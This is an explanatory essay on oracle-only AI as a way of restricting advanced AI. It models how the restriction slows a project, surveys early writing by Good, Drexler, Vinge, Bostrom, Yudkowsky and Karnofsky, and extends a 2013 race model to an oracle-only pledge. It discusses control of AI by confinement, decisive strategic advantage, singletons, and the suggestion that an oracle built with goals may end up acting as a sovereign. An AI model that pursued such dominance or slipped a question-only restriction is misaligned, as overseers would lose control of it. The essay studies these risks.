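# Oracle-only AI: what restricting an AI to answering questions means for competition and the concentration of power

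## What an oracle-only AI is, and how the restriction could slow a project

An oracle-only AI is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It may have more knowledge of chemistry or logistics than any human expert, but it places no orders, runs no laboratory and moves no money. People read its answers and decide whether to act on them. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes the idea as a recurring proposal for making a superintelligent machine safe.

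A company, state or group that builds and controls an advanced AI (a "project") gives up the AI's ability to act when it restricts the AI to answering questions, and a competing project may not do the same. An oracle does nothing until somebody asks it a question, so its effects depend a good deal on its operator, the person or body that decides what to ask and what to do with the answers.

### Oracles, tools and agents

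Bostrom's everyday example of an oracle is the pocket calculator, a very narrow one that beats any person at arithmetic but doesn't act on the result. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares the oracle with two other forms of AI. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. In the discussion below the summary, a reader suggested industrial robots as present-day genies and automated trading systems, which buy and sell without anyone approving each trade, as present-day sovereigns. Even an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision would count as a sovereign.

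Genies and sovereigns are both agents, meaning they choose and carry out actions over many steps to reach a goal. For example, a coding assistant given a bug report finds the faulty file, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. A tool is an AI that people use for tasks they direct and that pursues no goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example of a tool in a critique that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The software works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

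Some systems, such as calculators, are both tools and oracles. But an oracle is defined by giving only answers as output, and a tool by having no goals of its own, so an oracle could have goals and pursue them only through its answers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. They consider a question-answering machine in contact with a persistent world to be an agent already, one whose actions consist of text. This matters a great deal for safety but less for the speed of a project, because somebody else must still carry out the answer.

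The software around the model matters more. Suppose a project puts its question-answering model inside an ordinary program, which engineers call scaffolding, that carries out each answer and feeds the result back as the next question. The combination is an agent, even though the model still only produces text. In a strictly oracle-only project, a person decides whether to act on each answer.

### What a project could win

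The largest prize in a contest over advanced AI would be a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier post from the same reading group, looked for historical examples. One offered Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that these conquests owed much to disease and to the many local rebels who joined the Spaniards. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, and might serve as "strategic advisor" to one human faction in a war. An oracle could fill that role, since it works by advising people.

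The same reader also cited the American atomic monopoly just after 1945. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, and was unlikely to have collapsed over the loss of a few cities. Both cases are unclear because conquest takes people to carry it out, as well as a weapon or technique.

A project with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, and so create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could fend off any threat to its supremacy and would control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

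Concentration of power is therefore a separate matter, in which a few people or groups gain political, military or economic control with few checks on how they use it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from the sociologist Max Weber and defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even against resistance. Power in this sense is a matter of degree, and it can become concentrated even when the result is far from a singleton. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that today no country earns more than a quarter of world income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies.

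### What answers can do in a bid for dominance

A project seeking dominance has to do the research to obtain weapons, industrial methods or AI that others lack, plan how to use them, and carry out the plan. An oracle helps much more with some parts of this work than with others.

Much research produces a result that can be written down, such as a proof, a chip design or a training algorithm, and an oracle can give that result as an answer. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in 2026, many of them in a form that a computer can check, and an oracle could have delivered them all. Research that needs experiments is harder, because somebody must grow the cells, etch the chip or start the training run. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run experiments and wait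 for the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same obstacle in AI research, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

An oracle can reduce the number of experiments a project needs by proposing better ones, but it cannot run them. An agent can run the ones that take place inside a computer. With an oracle, these experiments go more slowly because a person has to start each run and bring the results back before asking the next question.

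An oracle is best suited to planning. The operator describes the situation and receives a strategy, with fallbacks if he asks for them. This works less well when the plan needs constant revision, because the person typing the questions becomes the slowest part of the system. A plan for building a factory can wait a few days for changes, but a plan for a conflict between computer networks may need them every few seconds.

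To execute a plan, someone has to act on the oracle's answers by signing contracts, pouring concrete, commanding troops or persuading a minister. An unrestricted AI could take over the work that can be done through a computer, such as placing orders, writing to suppliers or directing thousands of employees at once, but it could not pour concrete without robots. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a stylised model of people working with AI, lists laboratory work, clinical trials, hardware deployment and regulatory approval among the steps that AI agents cannot shortcut, however capable they are. Those steps delay projects with or without the restriction, so the restriction slows only the work that an AI agent could otherwise have done.

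The restriction also takes up the operator's own time. Liang divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying what one wants, checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the job into pieces that the AI can handle. In Liang's model a better AI reduces each of these, but as long as any of them remains, twice the work still takes twice the human effort. This is true of agents too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error in only 36.6% of attempts, and a supervisor who wants each stretch of work to come out right at least 80% of the time must check about every 22 steps. With an oracle, though, a person is involved at every step that requires an action. The size of the difference depends on how large each step is, because if the answer is a finished computer program, the operator may only have to run it. *Superintelligence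 15* makes a similar point about oversight: a daily check on an AI that does countless tasks in between is a small burden, while requiring a person to understand and approve every internal decision could make things very slow.

### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, a piece of algebra from the study of parallel computers, turns this into arithmetic. Take a body of work that people without AI would finish in one unit of time. Let h be the share that people must still do at their old speed, and let AI do the remaining share, 1 − h, faster by a factor s. The work then takes h + (1 − h)/s, and the whole speeds up by

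speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

As s grows, the speed-up approaches an upper limit of 1/h. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example with a large human share. If writing the candidate design takes 20% of the time and AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the job only 1.25 times faster.

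Now suppose that two projects have equally capable AI, which does its part of the work 100 times faster than people would. In the oracle project, people must still do a fifth of the original work, so h = 0.2. The work takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the old time, a speed-up of about 4.8. In the unrestricted rival project, people do only a fiftieth and agents do the rest, so h = 0.02. The work takes 0.02 + 0.0098 = 0.0298 of the old time, a speed-up of about 34. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger AI.

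| Speed of the AI on its share (s) | Oracle project (h = 0.2) | Unrestricted project (h = 0.02) | Unrestricted project's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 times | 8.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 | 4.8 times | 34 times | 7.0 times |
| 1,000 | 5.0 times | 48 times | 9.6 times |
| no limit | 5 times | 50 times | 10 times |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured h for a bid for world dominance, and the evidence on what autonomy adds to today's systems comes from much smaller tasks. The assumed speed-ups are also larger than some forecasts suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters considered scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even in those scenarios, they gave only an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two, a threefold speed-up.

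### Slower than whom?

In the example with s = 100, the oracle project is about seven times slower than its unrestricted rival but almost five times faster than anyone without advanced AI. Much of the disagreement about oracles arises because some writers have the first comparison in mind and others the second.

A programme that would take ten years by ordinary means takes the oracle project about 25 months and the unrestricted one under four months. If the oracle project has no unrestricted rival, because nobody else has comparable AI or because the others have accepted the same limit, it finishes almost eight years ahead of the rest of the world. If it does have such a rival, it needs a head start of about 21 months to finish level. The oracle project takes about seven times as long as the unrestricted one, and that factor is its restraint cost: how much slower or weaker a project is than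 the same project without the restriction. A high restraint cost is a reason to expect the project to lose a race against agents, but it shouldn't reassure people who have no AI at all.

Better AI does little for the oracle project once people are the bottleneck. In the table, increasing s from 100 to 1,000 raises the oracle project's figure only from 4.8 to 5.0, while the rival's rises from 34 to 48. The restraint cost therefore grows as the technology improves, but it can't exceed the ratio between the two human shares.

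How far this holds outside the example depends on the formula's assumption that every part of the work is indispensable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes that assumption for research. In its model, machines can do a share α of the tasks, human labour is L, and σ, a number below one, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). When σ is close to zero, this is Amdahl's ceiling again, 5 times the human workforce for α = 0.8 and 50 times for α = 0.98. When σ is 0.5, the ceilings rise to 25 and 2,500 times. Easier substitution would therefore put the oracle project further behind its rival, by a factor of 100 instead of 10, but also further ahead of everybody else.

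The formula also assumes that tasks are done one at a time. In practice, tasks can overlap, and *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges that elapsed time depends on which tasks must wait for others, competition for resources and whether people are available. An operator with enough people can run a hundred experiments or build ten factories at the same time. A government with thousands of engineers and officials would therefore probably lose less time to the restriction than a start-up with forty employees, even if both had the same oracle.

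That leaves the questions of whether the restriction slows the project and, if it doesn't slow it enough to matter, who holds the power that the oracle's answers bring. An oracle project might be too slow to win a decisive strategic advantage and still put its operator far ahead of every ministry, bank and army without one. Or the restriction might barely slow the project but leave the operator dependent on many soldiers, engineers and clerks, any of whom could refuse to cooperate.

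## Restraint and competition in early writing on superintelligence, 1965 to 2012

Early writers on superintelligence, an AI far better than any person at almost all intellectual work, wrote much more about competition than about oracles. They asked whether a country or a laboratory could risk holding back while others went ahead, and they usually meant holding back the whole technology. An oracle project gives up only the AI's ability to act and can still use its answers, so their arguments apply to it only in part.

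### Good's machines and the Cold War

Most later writers started from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

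Good's proviso requires the machine to answer the question of how to control it, and leaves the controlling to people. But in that passage Good puts no limit on what else the machine may do, and his opening sentence argues against any delay. Human survival, he wrote, depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A government that believed this would see holding back as more dangerous than going ahead.

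Good later changed his mind about the outcome. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which the writer James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

Good had written more directly about rival machines a few years before the famous paper, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He called them "futuristic oracles", long before Bostrom used the word for a restricted AI. Good's oracles would make political and economic suggestions, but they would also design low-grade robots and serve as their brains, so they were not restricted to answering questions. The robots would take orders from people while the main machines communicated continually with the robots' bodies. Good therefore expected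 the same machines to supply both the advice and much of the labour for carrying it out.

Good thought that there should eventually be only one of these oracles, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. He wrote playfully, guessing that it would all happen by 1978 and suggesting that the machines be housed in impressive boxes so that people would take their advice, but the idea was serious. Good's remedy for rivalry was a single system under shared control, and he didn't ask either country to hold anything back.

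The merger works only because the machines decide on it themselves. A machine that could only answer questions might recommend a merger to Washington and Moscow, but the two governments would still have to agree to it, and their failure to agree was the reason for wanting a merger.

### Drexler's leading force

The engineer Eric Drexler is best known for nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with molecular machines. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he gave AI a large role in nanotechnology because AI could design the machines. He expected automated engineering to matter more in the technology race than a computer that could converse like a person, and thought it might be easier to develop.

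His most striking example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford. Lenat gave it the two hundred pages of rules for a naval war game and a program that simulated battles between two fleets. EURISKO designed and tested fleets all night, and in the morning Lenat culled the designs and guided the program. He credited about 60% of the results to himself and 40% to EURISKO. At the national tournament in 1981, the other contestants laughed at the fleet, but it beat them. The sponsors changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet. In 1983 they told him they would cancel the competition if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

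EURISKO acted much like an oracle in this, producing designs while a person decided what to do with them. That was enough to beat everyone at a game that nobody connected with the program had played before. But a game is a very favourable case, because nobody has to build the ships.

Drexler thought real engineering would develop the same way. An engineer would type in goals and sketches, and the system would reply with tested designs, alternatives and explanations. As the systems improved, the engineer would increasingly just state a general goal and choose among good solutions. Drexler wrote that such systems could design military jets and missiles, among other things.

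Governments were already paying for this kind of work. Drexler listed a ten-year Japanese programme of $850 million, a five-year American military programme of $600 million and a five-year Soviet one of $100 million, all announced between 1981 and 1984. He argued that in these conditions, trying to stop advances in one city, county or country would at most let others take the lead. Stopping all visible work everywhere would only delay AI and let it mature in secret. A world state of immense power could stop it for good, but Drexler considered such a state extremely dangerous because national governments had already abused their power.

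Drexler's warning is an argument against stopping AI research, which an oracle project doesn't do. A country that builds only oracles still gets the weapon designs and the mathematics, while a country that bans AI research gets nothing from it. The warning therefore applies to the oracle project only to the extent that restricting its AI to answering questions puts it at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is small, the project may keep its lead.

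Drexler did support one kind of restraint, by whoever was already ahead. His assemblers were hypothetical machines that could build almost anything from atoms. He called the first organisation to develop them the "leading force", and presumed that a government or group of governments would control it. The leading force could give everyone limited assemblers that make houses, cars or computers but cannot make weapons or copy themselves without limit. It could also hand out sealed, thumb-sized laboratories in which anyone could build and test molecular devices. Each laboratory would let information out but destroy its contents if anyone tried to open it. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the useful designs for general use.

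The sealed laboratory resembles an oracle because only information leaves it and people then decide what to build. Drexler's purpose was partly to give the "trailing forces" behind the leader less reason to develop assemblers of their own, by making safe versions cheap and common first. He expected the human urge for power to lead somebody to succeed eventually, so restraint could only give people time to build defences.

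The rest of Drexler's plan is more aggressive. He thought that the leading force would probably gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and, if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, would use it to ensure that no opponent caught up. With automated engineering that worked a million times faster than human engineers, it could do a million years of engineering in one year, then build automated defences too strong for anyone else to match.

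In this scenario, restricting the AI to answers would slow the leading force very little. The AI produces designs and the assemblers build them, so people no longer have to do the manufacturing, and h in the bottleneck formula is close to zero. If a human operator passed an oracle's designs to a machine that can make anything, the oracle would be almost as fast as an agent, at least for making physical objects. Nobody has built such an assembler, but the same reasoning applies to a lesser degree to any automated factory that turns a design file into a product. How much the restriction slows a developer therefore depends on how automated the rest of the economy is, as well as on the AI.

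Drexler knew he was describing a great concentration of power. He asked his readers to pretend that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" could make policy for the leading force, and he called for institutions with strong checks and balances to guide the technology. He also described automated engineering as a market of many small programs, written by many people and spread over many machines. Such a market would be hard for any group to seize and abuse. His much later work on AI services develops a similar idea. But while the leading force had an overwhelming advantage, no outsider could enforce the checks and balances, so they would have to exist inside that force before it took the lead.

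### Vinge on inferior machines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more pessimistic about restraint. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought nobody could prevent it. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat. The economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is so compelling, he wrote, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

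Vinge gave very little evidence for this. The only prohibition he mentioned is fictional, the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He relied instead on a general view of human competitiveness and made the strong claim that it applied to every advance in automation. The relevant advance for an oracle project is the step from an AI that recommends an action to an AI that takes it. That step gives a large advantage where plans need constant revision but only a small one elsewhere.

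Vinge next considered a proposal closer to an oracle, Drexler's suggestion that people could surround a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge thought that physical barriers would fail. He also thought that rules built into the machine's mind, such as Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, would make it clearly less able than machines without them if they were strict enough to be safe, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

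"Answer questions and do nothing else" is a strict rule of this kind, although Vinge didn't discuss it. His reasoning is an early argument against restraint by a single project, and it depends on three conditions. The rule must make the machine noticeably worse at something its users want. The users must prefer the better machine despite the danger, either because they don't believe the danger is real or because most of it falls on other people. And somebody must be free to build the better machine for them.

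The second step is the least certain. If an unrestricted machine is most likely to harm its own operator, by losing his money or wrecking his factory, then a cautious operator has a selfish reason to prefer the restricted one. But if the danger is a small chance of disaster for everybody, he bears only a fraction of the expected harm and keeps all of the advantage. *Superintelligence 15* makes the related point that human oversight in general may be a small burden compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe and still be large enough to make well-supervised AIs uncompetitive, especially when it mostly guards against unlikely but terrible outcomes.

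Vinge also described how much capacity a restricted machine might leave unused. He imagined Asimov's dream come true as a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. An oracle would likewise be idle for much of the time between questions. A rival who let the same machine work on its own initiative could use that time, provided there was enough useful work that didn't depend on people.

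Vinge did not propose an oracle, but he discussed oracular software in his suggestions for "intelligence amplification", which means making people cleverer through computers and networks. He thought work on decision support was perhaps "too focussed on systems that are oracular", which give users information without taking enough guidance from them, and he asked for more symmetrical systems. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out how much such a team could do. He considered intelligence amplification a second route to superhuman intelligence, and probably a much easier one than pure AI.

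Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be a safer route, but he wasn't sure it was. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individual people creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge remarked that software for running group meetings, if used in politics, would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. Both remarks apply to an oracle that only a few people may consult. Even if the oracle is perfectly obedient, the advantage it gives its users over everyone else is dangerous.

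### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on acting alone

Like Vinge, Nick Bostrom thought superintelligence was coming. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) he argued that if it is feasible, somebody will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to take the risk at some point. A superintelligence could also help with other dangers, such as those of advanced nanotechnology, so it would be better to have it before they arrive. He concluded that the overall risk is probably smallest if people build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible.

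Bostrom's essay describes two kinds of superintelligence, and a system with general intelligence that only answers questions falls between them. He allowed that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, might be feasible as tools. A general superintelligence would be capable of making its own plans, so he thought it more appropriate to regard it as an autonomous agent. He focused on the machine's goals, which he thought should be philanthropic. One failure he warned about concerns power, since the creators might build a superintelligence to serve only a select group instead of humanity in general.

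Bostrom's 2006 journal essay on the singleton considers a world without rival powers. A singleton could solve coordination problems, including arms races, that independent powers might never solve. Nobody would have to give up the ability to act, or keep it, for fear of what a rival might do. But if the singleton turned out badly, so would the whole civilisation. Bostrom didn't connect this argument to question-answering machines.

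In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted strategies for reducing risk by how much cooperation they need. Some require everybody to cooperate, so a few defectors can ruin them. Others require a majority, for example of a country's voters or of United Nations members. A local strategy requires only one group with enough talent, determination and money to complete a particular task.

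Yudkowsky considered strategies that require everyone's cooperation unworkable, but thought that strategies requiring a majority could sometimes work over a long period. In his view, one group can speed up a desirable technology, but slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting one tends to require everybody. He put his hopes in a local strategy, which a single group could carry out. The first AI to pass a certain threshold of self-improvement might become powerful enough to prevent hostile AIs from appearing later, so a group that built a benevolent one first could protect everybody.

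A restriction to answers is hard to place in this scheme. A project can adopt it alone, and that may be enough if the project only wants to avoid causing a disaster itself. If it wants a world without dangerous agents, one careless rival can defeat that goal, so every project has to adopt the restriction. Alternatively, the oracle project could use its oracle's answers to get far enough ahead to stop the others from building agents.

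But a project that can stop all the others very nearly has a decisive strategic advantage. One project's restraint would therefore protect the world only if it hardly slowed the project down, and the operator would then have enormous power. If the restriction slows the project a lot, the operator is less of a threat, but the project is also less able to hold back others. It is hard to see how a lone oracle project could avoid both problems.

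In the same year Yudkowsky attacked the idea of an oracle itself, in a blog post called *Dreams of Friendliness*. In the passage that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, he wrote that people who reinvent the idea tend to assume that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. He replied that it needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan how to acquire knowledge, distil its sensor data and pick one answer from the vast number of possible ones. It may also have to improve its own code to become powerful. A person who says "7:30" when somebody asks the time doesn't feel any goal at work, but he has a whole brain organised for such tasks and a watch that he bought and learned to read.

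This safety objection also has consequences for a race. If a good oracle needs most of the machinery of an agent, an oracle project has to do almost as much research as a rival building an agent, and it remains close to having an agent itself. An operator who saw a rival pulling ahead could let the machine act, perhaps at short notice. This makes the restriction easier to adopt, but it gives other projects reason to doubt the operator's promise, and they might prepare for the operator to break it.

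How much of this follows depends on what kind of goals the machine needs. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that an oracle must search and select, but a chess program also searches and selects among moves without pursuing anything beyond the board. A machine might similarly have goals about which line of thought to follow but none about what happens after it answers. *Superintelligence 15* leaves open whether oracles without goals are feasible, and suggests that, on Yudkowsky's view, a project that set out to build an oracle might end up with a sovereign.

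### Tools instead of agents

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all at Oxford, used the present definition of an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. That comparison considers each system on its own, but a project in a race also has to consider what happens if it builds an oracle and somebody else builds an unrestricted AI.

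Holden Karnofsky faced this problem when he proposed tools as an alternative to agents in his long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, the source of the Google Maps example. In his account, both kinds of AI first use the available data to calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. All the software he knew of seemed to work as a tool, so he saw no reason to assume that very advanced AI would be an agent from the start.

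Karnofsky's tool delivers nearly the same thing as an oracle and has the same human bottleneck. Some people had told him that programmers would probably build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring common sense about safety out of short-sighted greed. Such a programmer would also be unlikely to apply the Singularity Institute's theory of how to give an AI benevolent goals, since that too would slow him down. Karnofsky thought the proper response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

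Karnofsky's reply is quite strong as an answer to the Singularity Institute, because a rival reckless enough to ignore the advice "build a tool" would probably ignore "build a benevolent agent" too. It is less useful to a tool project that is losing a race. Security measures require somebody with authority over every team that could build an agent, including teams in other countries, so in Yudkowsky's scheme they need at least a majority. The rival also may not be greedy. A government that believes its enemy is about to build an agent may decide, after careful thought, that building one first is the smaller risk. Vinge's argument was about people in this position, and Karnofsky's reply about greed doesn't address their case.

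Yudkowsky answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He thought Google Maps was a misleading example, because it minimises a simple quantity and a driver can judge the route by looking at it. He argued that a plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy would have an immense number of consequences, and the tool would have to select which to show. To select well, it would need a model of what people care about, which is a large part of the problem that the tool was supposed to avoid. Somebody would still have to study that problem full-time, whether the finished system was a tool or an agent. He also pointed out that he and others had already discussed the idea of an oracle.

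The reply is mainly about whether a tool would be safe and easy to build, but it bears indirectly on the race. It suggests that a tool project has to do much of the same difficult safety work as a careful agent project, and so would have less of a head start than Karnofsky's examples imply. A careless agent project could skip that work. On this view, the tool project is slower than its careless rival both in building its system and afterwards, when people have to carry out the tool's recommendations.

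Under either man's argument, the tool project could still ask its tool how to detect a rival's work, persuade that rival's government or defend against an agent, and good answers might help a great deal. Whether they would be enough depends on timing. Advice that arrives a year before the rival's agent is running gives people time to pass laws and build defences. Once the agent is running, people would have to carry out each piece of advice at human speed, while the agent could act without waiting for them.

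### Agreement about competition, disagreement about restraint

Nearly all of these writers expected competition to push projects towards more capable and less restricted machines. Vinge treated this pressure as a law of human nature, and Drexler saw it in national research budgets. Good also came to expect it late in life. Bostrom assumed that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky refused to rely on any plan that a few defectors could ruin. Karnofsky was the most doubtful, but he too considered what to do if the pressure turned out to be real.

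Early writers on superintelligence disagreed about whether it helps when one project holds back. Vinge thought it doesn't, because customers and armies would turn to whoever sold the unrestricted machine. Drexler thought a leader could gain time by restricting what it gave to others, but in his scenario the leader kept its own full strength in reserve. Karnofsky thought tools were the natural way to build software, so developers might give up little by holding back, and only reckless people would need to be stopped. Yudkowsky thought the useful thing a single group could do was build the right machine first, and he didn't think removing a machine's ability to act would make it the right one.

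This disagreement is partly about facts that none of them had. A project can accept a restriction and stay ahead if its lead is longer than the delay the restriction causes. Vinge wrote as though no project would have such a lead, while Drexler supposed that the first to build assemblers would have a far longer lead than it needed. Neither tried to work out how the size of a lead changes the risks a team is willing to take, which became the subject of a formal race model in 2013.

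## A model of careful and careless teams in a race, 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the short report a year after Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom's paper on oracles, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The model does not include an oracle, but an oracle-only project resembles a team that accepts a handicap for safety, so the model can help show what such a team gains and loses.

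### The rules of the race

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum m, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, and loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

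The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example, the careless winner's AI would have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI affects the outcome.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

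The maximum m determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If m is 10, a team that abandons all precautions gains only one point on a ten-point scale. If m is 0.1, a careless novice beats any careful expert. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets m as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

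### How much safety a team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own staff and funding but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

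Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Now one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning increases by ε/m. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/m.
- It would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs it ε/n.

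At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/m = 1/n, which gives

s = m/(ne),

or s = 1 if m/(ne) is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so disaster has a probability of 50% in the first race and 80% in the second.

A direct check confirms the two-team result. If both teams set their safety level at 0.5, each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those wins, so its expected value is 0.25. If one team drops to 0.4, it wins 59.5% of the time, but its expected value falls to 0.238. If it rises to 0.6, it wins 40.5% of the time and its expected value is 0.243. Neither change helps, so both teams stay at 0.5, even though both would be better off at 1, where each would win half the time with no risk.

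### Information, rivals and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If a team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams are more careful than weaker ones. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, with a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. That level is just low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by reducing its own safety further.

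For two teams with m = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge here because the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, while with private knowledge the risk is high only when both teams happen to be weak. Private knowledge can be worse when enmity is low and taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning. With m and e both at 0.5, the probability is 50% with no knowledge, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge, so teams that already know their own capability would reduce the risk of disaster by sharing it.

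The equilibrium formula shows that more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is again private knowledge. If m is 5 and e is 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and only 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. In the two-team example with m = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 brings both teams to full safety, though five teams would reach a safety level of only 0.4 at the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also recommend directing research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions gives little advantage.

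### An oracle-only pledge

The calculations below apply the model to an oracle-only pledge, which Armstrong and colleagues did not do themselves. The race has two teams, with m = 1 and e = 1, and one team promises to build only an oracle. For now, this is assumed to amount to full safety, s = 1, and to lower that team's score by a full point. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

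If the rival doesn't know about the promise, it stays at 0.5. The oracle team then scores a − 1 and the rival scores b − 0.5, where a and b are their capabilities, so the oracle team wins only if a is greater than b + 0.5. With a and b drawn at random between 0 and 1, this happens in 0.5²/2 of cases, or one in eight. The rival wins the other seven, and half of its victories are disasters, so the probability of disaster is 7/8 × 0.5, or about 44%. The oracle team has given up most of its chance of winning to reduce the danger from 50% to 44%.

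If the rival sees the pledge and believes it, the rival can choose a new safety level s. The oracle team now wins if a is greater than b + 1 − s, which happens with probability s²/2. The rival gets nothing from the oracle team's success, because e is 1, so it maximises its own chance of winning safely:

s(1 − s²/2) = s − s³/2.

This is highest where 1 − 3s²/2 = 0, so s = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The oracle team then wins s²/2 = 1/3 of the time. The rival wins two-thirds of the time and causes a disaster in 18% of those wins, so the overall probability of disaster is about 12%.

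| | Oracle team wins safely | Rival wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, both teams at 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Pledge that the rival doesn't see | 12.5% | 44% | 44% |
| Pledge that the rival sees and believes | 33% | 54% | 12% |

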